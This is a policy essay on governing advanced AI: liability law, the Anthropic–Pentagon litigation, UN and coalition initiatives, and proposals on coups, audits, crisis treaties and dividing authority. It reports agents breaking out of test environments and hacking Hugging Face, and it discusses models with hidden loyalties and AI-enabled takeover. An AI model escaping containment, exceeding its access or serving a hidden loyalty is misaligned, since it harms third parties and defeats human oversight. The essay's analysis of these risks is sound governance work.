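General law fills some of the gap without new AI statutes. Chesterman points out that AI, unlike early space travel, mostly changes activities that courts and governments already regulate. Some old laws need amending. For example, maritime law long defined a ship as "manned", and many countries make it a crime to leave a car unattended. He thinks existing product liability and human rights law can deal with much of the bias and unsafe design in AI systems. In his view, the main thing missing worldwide is a firm limit on AI that nobody could control or contain.

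In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says a global treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather Europe and the United States enforced European law and the laws against hacking, and made developers liable for damage. He expects the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

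A July 2026 incident shows some of the difficulties. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hacking laws usually require that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and it may be impossible to show that anyone at OpenAI did. Negligence law fits better because the victim must prove carelessness and damage, but not intent.

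Liability also works less well for the largest dangers. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $50 billion. If its developer would go bankrupt after paying $500 billion, the developer's own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Competition law can stop a merger that would concentrate control of AI, but it can also deter rivals from agreeing to slow down.

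### Anthropic and the Pentagon

General law mostly governed the clearest confrontation so far between a government and an AI developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used the model.

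In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If the second argument is right, a promise to obey the law offers little protection during a governance gap.

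On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government uses to keep unreliable suppliers out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

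Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth designated the company under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The courts reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She struck down the first designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a restricted model might fail during a military operation. It held that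 the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

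On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. By contrast, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

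On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The government could take away Anthropic's military work but could not make it change its terms, so neither side has proved simply the stronger. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars, yet its revenue kept growing fast, and the $200 million agreement was worth about one day of its third-quarter revenue. Hegseth's order to contractors was a much bigger threat to the company, and a judge removed it by applying the Constitution and ordinary administrative law.

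The restrictions themselves have done less well. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal may only change which model the military uses. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the limits would have held only if their employers had also refused. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. A statute on military AI and surveillance would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. It would also address the institute's objection, because elected legislators would set the limits.

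### The United Nations and the coalitions

International efforts began in 2023 with a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, after which several governments founded AI safety institutes. Chesterman recounts that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. He also cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven main international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred had joined none.

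The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, which assesses evidence but cannot make rules. The panel's September 2026 brief described the Hugging Face incident, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly that month, up from five four years earlier.

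On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

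China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both countries have a veto, so the Council cannot impose rules on either. The day before, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle AI's growth, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. As in 1946, a government confident of its lead sees little reason to insure itself against losing. The two countries did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents that week.

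Finland and Norway had launched a separate appeal on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders, from twenty countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI passes certain levels of capability. The appeal does not specify those levels. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

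France launched its own declaration on 9 November with five other countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when something goes wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

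Most of these countries have little leverage by Krasner's test, because American and Chinese companies can train a model without their consent. A few have more. European governments can together restrict access to a large market, as the AI Act already allows. The Netherlands, which signed both declarations, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines would be costly for the Dutch, and ASML relies on American parts, so the US government could retaliate. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal does not propose using either kind of leverage.

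## Proposed institutions for faster AI progress

### When leaders need fewer people

Many limits on power have depended on powerful people needing the cooperation of others. William III needed Parliament's taxes, Burkina Faso's president needed his army, and OpenAI's board needed the company's staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse, resign or strike. A leader whose AI systems did that work and obeyed nobody else would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

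Even partial automation might make unlawful orders easier to carry out. Suppose an order needs 100 officials, any one of whom can stop it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI that always obeys replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real officials watch what their colleagues do and one refusal seldom stops anything. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a model that always obeyed would remove the protection from every post it held, and one that reliably refused unlawful orders would restore it.

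The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as military strategy, and assumes that governments and armies give such systems essential jobs. No government has yet automated its army or civil service to this extent, but Forethought expects rivalry between countries to speed up automation. In one of its scenarios, an army under pressure deploys systems trained to obey both the law and the head of state before anyone has decided which takes priority.

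An intelligence explosion would also leave less time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine technology advancing ten times as fast while people think and legislatures meet at their usual pace. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

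### Rules, audits and shared access

Forethought proposes giving several parties the means to stop misuse of AI, and doing so before AI systems are capable enough to assist in it. Some rules would go into the documents that developers train models to follow, and others into laws and government contracts. The rules would require AI systems to obey the law and armies to buy their AI systems from several independent developers. They would also prevent any single person from commanding enough military AI to take over the state, and bar governments from using AI for party advantage.

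Outside auditors would check that a model had no hidden loyalty to a person or group. They would need access to its internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code and the records of how staff wrote it. After training, the developer would take a digital fingerprint of the model and store it in several places, so that later tampering would leave evidence. Security measures would also have to apply to senior executives, because Forethought regards them as the most serious insider threat.

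Developers would also share their best systems, so that no small group had capabilities everyone else lacked. They would share more dangerous capabilities less widely. Most strategic advice could go to the public. People who defend critical computer systems would get cyber capabilities first, and military capabilities would stay under the supervision of several government bodies.

Many of these measures need the consent of the executives and officials they would restrain, and Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of them. It still expects them to help, because some could not be changed without another party's agreement and a leader would struggle to find an excuse for removing those that impose little burden. Some people might also take power only if they had an easy opportunity. This last reason is plausible but hard to test, since there is no way to know who would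 have seized power if it had been easier.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since tested whether a contract can restrain a government. As Forethought had argued, the government could not rewrite its supplier's terms by itself. But it could punish Anthropic and buy from other developers, so a contract with one developer is a weak safeguard while its rivals accept looser terms.

Audits are likely to be weakest where they matter most, because if one developer is far ahead, outside auditors will understand its systems less well than its own staff do. Auditors can also depend on the companies they examine. Under the White House Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

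### Agreements made before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that rivals agree to share power before an intelligence explosion, but the eventual winner could still break its promise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests guarding against this by spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. If some of a leading country's computers and chip suppliers were abroad, its partners could withhold them when it broke a promise. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have spread atomic plants for a similar reason. Spreading data centres and chip suppliers among democracies would protect allies better than rivals, because China would gain little leverage from American data centres in Europe.

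AI might also make promises easier to verify. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI negotiators that could read both sides' secrets, report only the terms of a deal and delete the rest. An inspector built the same way could confirm that a country was complying without revealing targets or trade secrets. This could ease the conflict between openness and safety that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. But both governments would have to believe that the inspector had no hidden loyalty, and it might not be available until the race was nearly over.

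The main obstacle to a pact on superintelligence is that both the United States and China would have to agree, and the American government has said it is comfortably ahead. If they did agree, they could divide control of the technology between themselves and leave other countries with little protection.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) worry instead that legislators know too little about future AI to write good rules for it. They want governments to avoid strict regulation for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate later. Companies would report sensitive information about their most advanced models to a government agency and publish the rest. Employees could warn officials about serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if no law had been broken. Governments would test models themselves, hire more experts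 and perhaps keep a reserve corps for emergencies. They could also pass conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

Some early rules have not lasted. The American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, but the spread of personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure understates the full cost because it excludes earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because it would take much longer for Congress, which enacted only 27 laws in 2023, to change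 a statute.

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, raises a similar concern about the EU AI Act. The Act took more than three years to pass, and CFG warned that it would be hard to amend and might commit Europe to an approach that did not suit the way AI developed. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. Mistakes in the Act are therefore less permanent than CFG feared, though eight months could be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

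Building capacity requires fewer people to agree than a treaty does, because a national legislature can fund it and companies lose little. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each email officials every few months. The government abandoned even that rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Britain has gone further, giving its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

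Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes justify almost any expense, even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money achieves nothing. But the same stakes also increase the harm a government could do by abusing its new capacity. If a measure has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a disaster and a 1 per cent chance of helping a government cause an equally bad one, it is worthwhile only because the first chance is larger, and nobody knows the real figures. The argument is therefore much stronger for testing models than for giving officials new powers over them.

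Winter and Bullock accept much of this. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan and suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. In a later article, Bullock (2026) concedes that officials might still misuse new authority. One reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Even if an agency has excellent experts, it can still serve the interests of whoever can dismiss its leaders.

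Capacity preempts ad hoc power only if someone decides to use it. If legislators wait until the danger is obvious, they may have to write a law in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI companies have far more money to spend on opposing it. Legislators could avoid some of the delay by passing rules beforehand that take effect when a specified condition is met, provided that someone outside the companies can tell when that happens.

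### Plans held ready for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, consider binding global rules close to impossible at present. They expect such rules to become possible only after AI has done serious harm. Under their proposal, which they call second-best, governments would draft treaties now and keep them ready to sign. Governments would also agree on which events trigger emergency measures and give their AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis. Courts and legislatures would supervise any emergency powers, and developers would build ways to shut their systems down.

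Drafts prepared in advance have worked before. Diplomats wrote an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant chemicals, years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also examine three crises that produced very different responses.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies suffered at once. Central banks and finance ministries understood how the panic spread and already had the power to act. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Under some of these rules, a bank now automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital when its score for importance to the financial system passes a threshold. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

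The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. A security researcher stopped it that evening by buying an internet domain name. Britain later centralised its response to cyberattacks. Little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or a plan.

Covid-19 did far more damage than the financial crisis but produced weaker international rules. The official death toll is more than seven million, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization could not compel governments to cooperate, and they argued about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. The recent Pandemic Agreement leaves important commitments non-binding.

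Nuclear accidents also show that severity alone does not bring about a treaty. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did no harm abroad and led to stricter American rules but no new treaty. Chernobyl spread fallout across much of Europe in April 1986. Within five months, governments had negotiated two conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. They could move this fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had the necessary experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan.

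Preparation also helped protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that industrial gases could damage it, but governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. By then a United Nations agency had laid the groundwork for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell.

These cases suggest that a disaster is more likely to lead to an international agreement when a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are compatible, and a workable remedy is ready. These five conditions overlap and come from a small number of famous disasters, so they are a rough guide at best. AI would probably do badly on several of them. After a serious failure, experts might disagree about whether to blame the model, the company using it or an attacker. No AI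 institution has the atomic agency's standing, since the UN's scientific panel can only assess evidence. Governments can prepare an institution and a remedy, but they have less control over how clear the cause will be.

Timing is the greatest weakness of these plans. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the five months between the Chernobyl accident and the conventions that followed would contain about four years' worth of change. The plans also assume that a crisis will leave governments able to respond. Governments can still act after a financial crash, but an event that gave one company or leader decisive power might leave nobody able to put the treaty into effect. A government that decides when a crisis begins may also be slow to declare it over, as some were during the pandemic.

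### Dividing authority

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, because AI now makes decisions and directs information on a scale that once required large organisations. It does not claim that these systems are conscious. It argues that each of the four should limit the others, as the branches and levels of American government are supposed to do.

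At the local level, communities could veto an AI system, and a system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. Public, private and open-source developers would compete. At the national level, independent bodies could demand documents and punish violations, and the law would reserve some decisions, such as criminal sentences, for people.

One of their examples shows public pressure working. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades after cancelling school exams. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and public anger forced ministers to return to teachers' assessments. Pupils could see their own results and knew whom to blame. A hidden system that influenced thousands of smaller decisions would be harder to resist. Calling AI an actor could make resistance even harder if it draws attention away from the officials who chose to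 use the system. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave the question of liability to future work.

Dividing authority also slows decisions. Suppose five independent bodies review every risky use of AI, and each wrongly approves 20 per cent of dangerous uses and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe ones. If all five must agree, only about one dangerous use in 3,000 is approved, but 41 per cent of safe uses are rejected. If three approvals are enough, about 6 per cent of dangerous uses are approved and fewer than 1 per cent of safe ones are rejected. These figures hold only if the bodies judge independently. Five bodies that owe their positions to the same president, or take advice from the same AI model, may make the same mistakes.

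Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall. Their full plan would need new laws at several levels of government, which would take years. Some parts could start without national agreement, as when Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated gene splicing even though Congress never passed a law on it. However, a city could not veto a model that a company trained elsewhere and used only internally.

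### Guardians with too much power

A body strong enough to stop anyone from gaining control through AI might itself become the main danger. Forethought raises this concern about proposals to merge American AI development into a single national project. A merger could reduce racing, fund more safety work and make secrets harder to steal. But outsiders would know too little to audit the project properly, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems. If a merger were necessary, Forethought would want courts, legislators and preferably allied countries to oversee it.

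The danger is smaller when a body can stop others from using AI but cannot use the most advanced systems itself. A court that blocks a model does not gain access to it. Hall's outside board is safer for the same reason, because it could delay releases but would not run the company. Still, the Federal Radio Commission protected the largest companies through its control over who could broadcast, even though it owned no stations. An AI licensing agency could similarly protect the leading developers, which would strengthen the private power it was meant to limit.

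Winter and Bullock reply that many useful measures barely increase a government's ability to threaten its citizens. This is convincing for safety tests and whistleblower protections, but less so for detailed reports on companies' most capable models, which officials could also use to decide which systems to demand for their own use. Giving legislators from several parties access to the same reports would reduce that risk but lead to more leaks.

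### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that ordinary institutions will have so little time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads in a similar way, courts, regulators and employers can correct many problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because this would create a single point of failure. They would rather strengthen many separate defences.

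Their view does not rule out faster change. In November 2025, they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI able to do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments need the capacity to follow the industry's developments and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. People who disagree sharply about the speed of AI progress can therefore support much of what Winter and Bullock propose.

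Slow adoption is reassuring about dangers that depend on wide use. Replacing most of an army or civil service with AI would take years, and many people would have a chance to object. Slow adoption is less reassuring about a developer that uses its own models for research, because the developer does not have to wait for others to adopt them. A rule that covers only products on the market would miss this use. A national version of California's reporting rule for internal models could give officials some warning, however quickly AI spreads elsewhere.
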